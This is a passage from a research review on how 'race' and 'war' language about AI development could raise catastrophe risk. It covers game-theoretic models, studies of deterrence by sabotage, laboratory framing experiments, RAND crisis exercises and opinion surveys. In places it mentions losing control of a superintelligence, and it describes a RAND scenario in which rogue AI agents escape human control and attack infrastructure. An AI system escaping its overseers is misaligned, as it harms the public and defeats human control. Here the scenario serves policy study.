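In the model, race and war language could increase risk by raising enmity. When µ = 1, persuading two teams that a rival's victory would be a calamity, so that enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Language could also change what the leader believes about its lead. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.8 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.8. If someone convinces it that its lead is only 0.2, it will choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise from 20% to 80% even though the rival has done nothing. This second case extends the original model,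 which assumes that what teams know is true. Real effects would surely be smaller, since real developers can't trade safety for speed as freely as teams in the model can.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows the role of beliefs. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth 0 and losing to the rival is worth v, which corresponds to 1 − e in the model above. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 30% if one does and 50% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer wins 90% of the time, and if both race or neither does, each country is equally likely to win.

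| What happens | Value to one country | v = 0 | v = 0.4 | v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| It races alone | 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1v) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Only its rival races | 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9v) | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Both race | 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5v) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice when 0.63 + 0.07v is more than 0.45 + 0.45v, which means v is below 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.25 + 0.25v is more than 0.07 + 0.63v, which gives the same threshold. So the country's choice depends on how bad it thinks losing would be, not on what it expects the rival to do.

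At v = 0.4, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 0.35, although each would get 0.63 if neither raced. At v = 0.8, neither races and each gets 0.81.

The total war frame amounts to setting v near 0, since it treats defeat as about as bad as extinction. But countries can start racing well before v gets that low. If v falls from 0.5 to 0.45 for both countries, they switch from holding back to racing, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to 50%.

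If the technology is much safer, with risks of 2%, 6% and 10% instead of 10%, 30% and 50%, the threshold rises to about 0.9. Countries at v = 0.8, which used to hold back, now race, and their risk of catastrophe is 10%, the same as before the technology improved. Telling governments that AI is safe can therefore also start a race, even if no one criticizes the rival.

Suppose instead that the first racer brings nearly all the danger, so that the risk is 10% if neither country races, 55% if one does and 60% if both do. Racing against a rival that holds back is now always worse than holding back too, even at v = 0, where racing gives 0.405 and holding back gives 0.45. But if the rival is already racing, joining in adds little risk and is the better choice when v is below about 0.76. In that case the game is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each country wants to do whatever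 the other does.

In a trust dilemma, a country's best choice depends heavily on whether it thinks its rival is racing. At v = 0.4, it should race only if it is more than about 74% sure that the rival is. At v = 0, about 23% is enough, because it loses only 0.045 by wrongly racing but 0.155 by wrongly holding back. So the race frame can do damage by making a country more confident that its rival is racing, while the total war frame can do damage by lowering the confidence it needs before it joins in.

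### Whether AI has the payoffs of an arms race

Much therefore depends on which game AI developers are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a "rivalry coefficient". In this model, alignment work slows capability growth, so each country cuts alignment work to the minimum.

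This measure of security, however, has no term for catastrophe. Cutting alignment does a country no harm in the model, so the country would gain from it even if the rivalry coefficient were zero. The result therefore comes mostly from leaving out the danger rather than from rivalry.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accounts for the danger of building by comparing two races in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). The first is an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has, which is ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. The second is a suicide race like the one Tegmark describes, where the possibility that others will build gives nobody a reason to build.

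Few people are sure that AI would kill everyone, so Grace also considers a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds. If the other player holds back, holding back is worth 0 and building is worth −1 on average, because building uses up one unit and the builder is as likely to lose ten as to win ten. If the other player builds, building is worth −6 on average and holding back is worth −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other.

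With the same payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and the worse choice whatever the rival does if it is above 90%. Between the two, the game is a trust dilemma. Grace made up the payoffs, so these thresholds aren't estimates. But in her game being conquered is exactly as bad as extinction, which is the total war frame's main assumption, so even someone who accepts that assumption may not be in an arms race.

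She also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case AI is fairly safe, with a 7% chance that an unaligned system causes doom and another 7% chance that it locks in a mediocre outcome. The opponent puts everything into speed but uses half of the player's safety work. A player that puts everything into safety has no chance of coming first. The player still does best by working only on safety, even though these conditions seem to favor racing, because getting a reckless opponent halfway to full safety is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely. This result depends heavily on how much safety work the opponent would use, and half seems optimistic for a secretive military rival. Grace claims little more than that the spreadsheet shows it isn't obvious whether to go faster or slower.

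Grace reports her friends' reply that if there is any hope of surviving, and the other side will build AI anyway, it might be worth racing so that the survivors live under better values. The other side might also be more foolish and lock in a badly thought-out version of what it wants. This is a serious argument, but it relies on v being very low. She suspects that any humans with a superintelligence to help them would have a similar chance of creating a good world.

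Part of the problem is that people overestimate how careful they are. In *Time* in 2023, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds this reasoning among AI founders. Elon Musk, for example, presented his company xAI as a correction to competitors whose AI he thought was misaligned. In the paper's model, the chance that AGI is aligned depends on the time spent on safety research, so launching immediately almost guarantees failure.

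Overconfident countries can start a race that they would avoid if they knew the true risks. In the version of the worked example where one country racing alone brings a 55% risk, neither country starts. If each wrongly believes that its own racing would bring only a 30% risk, both start whenever v is below 0.47.

This is consistent with AI companies moving as fast as they can. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes people who are racing from people who have good reason to race. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that the cities are racing doesn't show whether any of them should open its gate.

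### If first place really is decisive

Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous even for the leader if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage and states were rational and well informed. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. People who want to race can use the first to argue that the prize is too large to leave to a rival.

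One danger of a race is that rivals attack the leader. An AI that could defeat a nuclear power would threaten their survival, so they would have a strong reason to destroy it before it was ready. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals hadn't noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't need to race them. It could try to build the AI in secret, but a project that size would be very hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the work have more reason to bomb the project.

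The point about rivals who haven't noticed holds only for a country that races out of fear. A country that wanted to dominate the world would have a strong reason to hurry if its rival were unsuspecting. Katzke and Futerman leave this case out because they assume, as advocates of racing usually do, that states mainly want to survive.

The other dangers apply even if nobody attacks. An AI that can overpower every army would be especially dangerous to lose control of, and the sudden leap in capability that would make it decisive would also make it hardest to control. If its owners do keep control, they would have the same advantage over everyone else at home as over foreign armies. A company, a project leader or a part of the security services could use it to stage a coup, which might end democracy in the country that won a race meant to protect it.

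Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race anyway. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance that the US would lose control of a superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will prefer the 10% risk. But if they consider it less than half as bad, and think China would keep control of its AI, they should hold back.

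The physicist Arthur Compton, who was involved in a real race, took the opposite view. Recalling the fear that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He set the highest acceptable risk at about three in a million, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). So even people who think they are in a total war needn't set v at 0.

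Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the racers' own prisoner's dilemma and change it step by step. At first each country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. They then make three changes:

- They cut the value of both racing from 2 to 1. Misaligned AI is only one of several ways in which a race could end in catastrophe, and better alignment wouldn't prevent preventive war or deliberate misuse. A race also hurts alignment research. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level.
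- They cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader may not gain a decisive advantage. It might have to be many levels ahead of its rival instead of one, and the rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.
- They raise the value of both holding back from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own and make war less likely.

The result is a trust dilemma. The first change makes a race worse but leaves each country with the same reason to join it. The second weakens that reason, because racing alone is now no better than holding back together. But a smaller cut, from 4 to 3.5, would have left the prisoner's dilemma in place, and the third change assumes that cooperation works, which is much of what the racers deny. The tables make the argument easier to follow but add little support for it.

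Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no country is in the position of being certain that its rival will race whatever happens, since a country's own racing can persuade its rival that racing is necessary. They don't say what a country in that position should do. Rendall and colleagues make the related point that a state that wrongly fears a first strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

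In their paper on the triple risk, Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan for using an American lead. For the plan to work, the US would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either persuade China to accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

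*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of two states, a leader and a laggard, that can each race or pause. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing brings none. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of a safe win. Both states pause out of self-interest if the harm is large enough, and both race if it is too small, with the temptation to race greatest when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of harm, the states may face a trust dilemma, or pausing may be acceptable to the leader while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it.

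In this model, states are more inclined to race when confident about what it takes to build superintelligence. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information, and it suggests that confident announcements of AGI within a few years could encourage a race even if they mention no rival. The model assumes that a pause is perfectly safe, which makes pausing look better than it would be, since a government might, for example, cheat. Two of the modellers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, but they state their assumptions clearly enough for a sceptic to change them.

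### Stopping a race by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can prevent a bid for dominance without trusting each other. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to a superintelligence that could dominate or destroy the others, the others disable the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres as a last resort. Under the proposal, no state attempts a bid for dominance because each knows the others would respond this way.

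They believe this is roughly the situation already, because data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. They also want states to agree in advance on which attacks count as more serious and to build large data centres far from cities.

In the worked example, suppose the threat of sabotage cuts a lone racer's chance of winning from 90% to 50%. Racing alone then gives 0.7 × 0.5 × (1 + v), which is always less than the 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 + v) from holding back. Nor does a state gain by joining a rival's race. The value of v no longer affects the choice, so even states that see the contest as a total war would hold back.

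A threat of sabotage is more believable if states think losing is intolerable, because nobody would bomb a nuclear power's data centre over a modest disadvantage. That belief can therefore lead to a race or to a standoff, depending on whether sabotage works.

A standoff built on that belief is fragile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system there. A false story about a rival's race could cause this mistake. They also expect deterrence to work only for a while, since better algorithms and more widely spread computing will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. Deterrence also requires every important state to believe in the threat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments will take superintelligence seriously enough to go to war over what looks like harmless research,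 although they might if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

### How much trust restraint needs

The racers' most practical reply is that a country can't see whether its rival is holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a bid for dominance, but they also reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armies want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and that a treaty nobody can check would be "toothless" because each side would expect the other to continue in secret.

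Katzke and Futerman answer that checking needn't be perfect in a trust dilemma, because a country that believes its rival is holding back has no wish to cheat. How sure it has to be depends on the payoffs:

| Payoffs from | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |
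| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after their changes | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Grace, with a 50% chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 | 80% |

In the first row, for instance, a country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. These are equal when p is one ninth, or about 11%. A country could reach that level of trust with almost no inspection, though 80% might require a great many inspectors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to take only the order of their numbers seriously. That is sensible, but the order shows only that some amount of trust would be enough, and the racers' objection is about how much is needed.

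Compliance is also hard to check. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a country's defences. This is a serious problem for AI in general, which both armies and ordinary businesses use. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to check, because it would need enormous data centres and would be separate from civilian AI.

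The data centres are visible, but the separation is harder to believe in now that companies use the models they sell to ordinary customers to help develop the next ones. An inspector might easily count the chips in a building but find it very hard to tell what they were being used for. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make counting chips inadequate.

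They see more promise in sharing safety research, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. This kind of help needs no inspections. But it could lead countries to race more because they feel safer, as happened in the worked example when the risks fell.

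### What the models leave out

None of these models represents the language used to describe AI development. They use numbers for how bad it is to lose, how likely the rival is to race and how dangerous racing is, and a modeller can change any of these without explaining why a government's opinion changed. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on their perceptions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their tables don't capture how racing changes what a rival believes.

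Most of the models also assume that players know the payoffs and reason correctly about them, so a metaphor wouldn't influence them much. Language can matter even to these players in a trust dilemma, because such a dilemma has two stable outcomes and talk may help them settle on one. Otherwise, language matters only to the extent that real officials behave differently from the players in the model. Grace suspects that they do, and that people find the idea of a race "much stickier than alternatives" even when the incentives don't fit it. Nobody could confirm this suspicion from a payoff table, which is one reason researchers have also had people play out races in the laboratory.

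The same words can also change several values in a model at once. A vivid warning about superintelligence can make catastrophe seem more likely and losing the race seem worse, and the models don't show which effect is larger.

The models also don't show how close real governments are to changing their minds. In the first version of the worked example, officials who put v at 0.1 will race with or without talk of total war, and officials who put it at 0.9 would need a great deal of persuading to race. Such talk makes a difference mainly to officials who put v a little above 0.47.

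## Experiments in which people play out a race

An experimenter can change the wording of a game's instructions without changing the players' payments. So far, though, researchers have mostly studied the race and the wording separately.

### A race for "technological supremacy"

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a "technological race". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

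At the end, the winner could suffer a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk, and the loser faced none.

The table below shows expected earnings, in points, for a nine-round race under the payment rules. The last column shows what players did from the second round on.

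| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56.4% |

When the maximum risk is 90%, two reckless players do much worse than two careful ones. But a lead of half a step is enough to win, so a player does better by being very slightly less careful than a careful rival. When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do a little better than two who never do, so it's hard to call their choices a failure of safety.

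Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data, and the results didn't support them. They expected players facing a 90% risk to be more careful than players facing a 60% risk, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected each player's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict who would choose Unsafe, but it didn't.

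The researchers added the 10% group later, after noticing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, and the difference was just statistically significant. But it played later than the others, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in choices was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. So the experiment is rather weak evidence that the size of the risk mattered.

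The researchers also ran an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, looking for patterns they hadn't predicted. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was 0.640 (p = 0.001), or 0.607 (p = 0.002) after allowing for the player's own first choice. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level with the opponent, a coefficient of 0.640 means that the odds of choosing Unsafe nearly double if the opponent has just done so. If that player would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, they would now choose it about 65% of the time.

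The evidence that players choose Unsafe more often when they fall behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to this effect. The coefficient for each step of lead was −0.238 (p = 0.113), or −0.296 (p = 0.048) after controlling for the first choice, so only the second is significant at the 5% level. Both figures apply only when the two players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the paper's coefficients imply that those in front were slightly more likely to choose it again. This may be because habitually reckless players tend to end up in front.

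Even the copying looks less certain in another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout and lowers the coefficient to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Players who opened with an Unsafe choice also tended to make more Unsafe choices later, but that link wasn't quite significant in the fullest version of the analysis (0.217, p below 0.1). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these figures as the effect of one round's choice on the next.

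None of these results test the race frame. Every group read that they were competing for "technological supremacy" (AI wasn't mentioned) and that the other player was "the competitor", so this wording can't explain differences between groups. Everyone also had a rival, so the experiment shows how people behave in a competition, but not how competing changes their behavior. It is mainly relevant to the third step from words to catastrophe, in which one side's decisions change what the other side does, and it gives the critics some support on that step.

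### The same game under two names

Psychologists had already tested wording in other games. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds, calling it the Wall Street Game for some and the Community Game for others. The rules and the money were the same, but in a comparison of 48 people, cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name.

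Other people who tried to predict the players' choices greatly underestimated how much the game's name would matter. A player's reputation for being cooperative did not predict how that player behaved. If officials make the same mistake, they will pay close attention to their rivals' character and very little to what they themselves call the contest.

Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Social framing effects* (2012), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues compared a Community Game with a Stock Market Game among 448 people and found a gap of 18.5 points. A review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists 11 such experiments and reports a significant difference at the 5% level for only those two. The largest, with 528 people, compared "Teamwork" with "Paying Taxes" and found a gap of 8.7 points, which narrowly missed significance. A study of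 52 people found 8.9 points less cooperation under the Community name than under a banking one. Names probably do matter, but much less than the first result suggested.

The review team also ran its own experiment in Zurich with 188 people. Players in groups of four each received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the group divided it equally. Each point a player put in returned only 0.4 points to that player but 1.6 to the group. In a single round, calling the game the Wall Street Game or the Community Game made no difference to contributions. Players then played ten more rounds with changing partners. Contributions started at similar levels under both names, but fell steeply in the Wall Street Game and held up in the Community Game, averaging 7.4 and 11.2 points respectively over the ten rounds.

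A third group played under the plain title "Game" and averaged 8.3 points, which wasn't significantly different from the Wall Street figure. So the friendly name seems to have helped more than the competitive name hurt. If AI policy works the same way, dropping the word "race" would achieve less than replacing it with a good description. The Community name worked mainly on people who had already shown, in a separate task, that they cared about what others received, and had little effect on selfish players.

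This is a lot to conclude from one experiment. The researchers held only two sessions for each name, and players in a session kept meeting one another, so a single unusually cooperative session could account for much of the gap. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports higher contributions in the Wall Street Game than in the Community Game, the reverse of the earlier result. People who hear a word may not find it hostile, even if its critics do.

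### Why it matters whether words work through beliefs

A game's name could change behaviour by changing what players want or what they expect from others. Ellingsen and colleagues tested these two explanations. If the word "Community" makes people want to cooperate, it should do so even when they don't have to guess what the other player will do. The researchers tried one version in which only one player controlled her own action, and another in which the players moved in turn, so that the second could see the first one's choice before responding. The effect of the name disappeared in both, and they concluded that it had worked by changing what players expected of each other.

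Other studies mostly agree. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) reports that the labels had no effect in a game where one person divides some money and the other has no say. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership*, the difference between the two names disappeared once the researchers took account of what players expected from others and what they thought others expected from them. The Zurich results fit less well. Expectations were the best predictor of contributions, but they didn't differ between names in the first round and diverged only as people watched each other play.

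Countries in a trust dilemma are in a similar position to these players, since each wants to hold back if the other will. In the worked example where a country should race if it is more than about 74% sure its rival will, a government that was 65% sure would hold back. Talk that raised its estimate to 75% would lead it to race, even if it wanted a race no more than before.

The effect of race talk would also depend on who heard it. In these experiments, both players knew the name of the game, and each could assume that the other knew it too. Similarly, when an American official gives a public speech about winning the AI race, Chinese officials hear it, and American officials know that the Chinese have heard it and may be preparing accordingly. A secret memo with the same words would not create this shared knowledge, although it could still change how its readers felt about losing.

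The belief route also suggests inspections as a remedy. If a game's name stops mattering once players can see each other's moves, inspections would make hostile language less dangerous as well as making cheating harder. Race talk should do more damage when it concerns things rivals can't easily see, such as secret training runs, than when it concerns chip factories, which satellites can photograph.

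There is good reason to expect words to matter less between states than between anonymous players, who have almost nothing except the game's name to go on. Governments have spies, trade figures and the rival's published models. But most of this information is about what a rival can do. In a trust dilemma, a government has to guess what the rival intends, which is much harder to discover.

### Crisis games with officials

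Some exercises come closer to real decisions by asking officials and experts to act out a crisis. In Intelligence Rising, teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). People who had run the game reviewed 43 sessions over four years and reported that racing tended to destabilise the simulated world, and that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last.

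These are the impressions of facilitators, who also help decide what happens in the game. The game is also framed as a race before anyone makes a choice, because each player takes the part of a leading actor in what Axios calls "the AI race". The sessions can therefore show how people try to get out of a race, but not whether they would have started one.

The think tank RAND runs shorter exercises, in which participants play senior American officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario named Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for help.

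Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an entente with China. (Amodei wants an entente against China instead.) Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures.

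This is what we would expect to see if beliefs about the prize led to decisions, which is the second step from words to catastrophe. But nobody assigned those beliefs at random. Someone who already distrusted China might both dismiss the safety risks and favour acceleration, without the discussion having changed their mind. Every group also received intelligence that China was racing. It would have been useful to compare these groups with one whose intelligence described a cautious China.

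A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, comes closer to giving people two explanations for the same event. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the exercise, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. Participants said that if China had done it, the attack would be an act of war, and the US should quickly pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, but they didn't think the US could do both.

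Participants wanted nearly opposite policies depending on whether the explanation was a Chinese attack or a runaway AI, even though the deaths and damage were the same. Policy can therefore depend heavily on whether officials see a rival or a shared danger. This isn't evidence about wording, however, because the two explanations differ on a matter of fact, and it is sensible for officials to respond to them differently. A race or war framing would do its damage earlier, by making China seem the likely culprit before the evidence was in. Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, so a wrong first guess might be hard to reverse.

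RAND's design shaped these results. A session lasts two hours, a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and participants receive prepared options from their supposed staff. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control, and in the second half they told participants that rogue AI agents were to blame. Everyone plays an American, so nobody representing China can refuse an offer of cooperation or break a deal. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere rather than current or former government staff. The exercises seem well suited to RAND's purpose of finding out what governments should prepare for, but they can't show how often a real government would choose to race.

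### From paid players to governments and companies

The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to governments. Players in the race experiment could earn at most a £5 bonus on top of a £2 fee, so they had far less at stake than a government that fears for its nation's survival. They also decided alone, in at most two minutes, and couldn't talk to each other, whereas governments have hotlines, lawyers and months to argue. However, one of the Wall Street experiments used Israeli pilots and instructors, which suggests that students aren't the only people who respond to a game's name.

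AI companies are a better match for the race game, since they make repeated choices and watch what their rivals release. But players saw exactly when their opponent had chosen Unsafe, while a company can see that a competitor has launched a new model without knowing which tests it skipped. If companies copy each other's carelessness, they will often be copying what they believe their rivals did, so talk could influence them more than it could influence the players.

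Another difference is that a setback in the game hurt only the winner. A careful player who lost the race kept everything, but an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that had done nothing reckless. That risk makes being careful while a rival races much less attractive, but it does the same to joining the race if racing adds to the danger. It's therefore hard to say whether people would be more or less cautious in a real AI race than in the experiment.

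The obvious next experiment would combine the two kinds of study. All players would play the race game for the same payments, but one group would read about a technology project, another about a race for supremacy and a third about a war for survival. Before each round, the researchers would ask players how likely their opponent was to choose Unsafe, and pay them for accurate answers. In half of the pairs, one player would see the other's choice before making her own. If war language made players choose Unsafe more often only when they had to guess the rival's choice, it would be changing their beliefs about the rival. If it had the same effect when they could see that choice, it would probably have made losing feel worse, which corresponds to a lower v in the models. Another version could make a setback wipe out both players' earnings.

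This wouldn't be expensive. If about half of the players open with an Unsafe choice under the neutral wording, it would take roughly 110 players per wording to detect, with 80% reliability, an effect on first choices as large as the one Ellingsen and colleagues found. An effect of ten percentage points would take about 390. At the rates Fernández Domingos and Han used, paying three groups of 390 would cost less than £8,200 even if every player earned the £7 maximum, and most would earn much less.

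Officials could take part in a version of it too. RAND had run its crisis exercises 52 times by October 2025, according to Girven, who works there. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 people, and *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND could give half of the groups a briefing that describes a Chinese AI programme as a bid to win the race, and give the others the same facts without the metaphor. People in one room influence each other, so each session would count as roughly one observation. Even 52 sessions would reveal only a large effect, but the strongest critics of the race frame predict one.

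## Tests of race and war messages on public opinion

Far more people have answered surveys about AI and China than have taken part in laboratory experiments that simulate an AI race. Some of these surveys test messages by randomly assigning people different texts to read, so a large enough difference in their answers must come from the texts. Researchers have compared "war" with "race" and have tested messages about AI and China, but nobody seems to have done both in one experiment.

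### A war on a problem

The most direct comparison of the two metaphors is about climate change. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, gave people one of three versions of a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. One version called these efforts a war against climate change, another called them a race against it, and the third used no metaphor. The facts were the same, but the wording differed to fit the metaphor, such as "combat" in the war article and "go after" in the race article. About 3,000 Americans took part online, according to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*.

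People who read the war article thought climate change was more urgent and riskier than people who read the race article did, and they were more willing to change their own behaviour. Whether the deadline for cutting emissions was near or far off made no difference. People who read the version without a metaphor tended to fall in between, so calling the effort a race may have made it sound less urgent.

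The effect may still be small. With roughly 1,000 readers per version, even a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) would usually be statistically significant. Another experiment, with 310 people, found no significant difference between a war metaphor and the neutral word "problem", but it was too small to detect an effect of that size.

Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, tested a war frame for climate change on 63 liberals and 63 conservatives. Fear rose in both groups, especially among Republicans, but attitudes changed mainly among Democrats. Neither group became angrier. The samples are too small to reveal much about the difference between the parties, but the results suggest that a war metaphor can frighten people without changing what they want to do.

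These results may not support using war language about AI, though its defenders think it mobilises people. In a war on climate change, the enemy is the danger itself, so everyone is on the same side and people who feel more urgency have a reason to do more about the danger. In an AI war with China, the enemy is another country, and urgency is a reason to build AI faster, which may add to the danger. China, unlike the climate, can also hear what American politicians say and respond. Wang's advertisement wasn't about a war on AI accidents, which would be the equivalent of the climate article.

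The race metaphor changes in the same way. A race against climate change has a deadline but no competitors, so nobody can win it by taking more risks than a rival.

Psychologists have found that war language, even when it is directed at a problem, encourages people to reduce some risks but discourages them from reducing others. Much of AI safety consists of waiting and testing, and it isn't clear that people who think they are at war will be more in favor of either.

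### The arms race experiment of 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested messages about an AI contest with China on 2,000 American adults. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the US and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. About a quarter of them read nothing more. Each of the others also read one of three messages:

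- The nationalist message argued that the US should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked government memo that compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they couldn't understand or control. It quoted Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
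- The common-humanity message gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on the dangers of AI and on the good it could do for the world.

Everyone then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The averages below are calculated from the published percentages and exclude people who answered "I don't know".

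| Message | Agree with more military AI | Average score | Agree with cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| War-risk | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common-humanity | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

Only one of the six effects was statistically significant. The war-risk message reduced support for investing in military AI. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% reduction, which probably refers to the average score. It can't mean percentage points, because the share who agreed fell by only three points. The average score fell by about 31% when calculated from the published percentages, and statistical adjustments could explain the difference.

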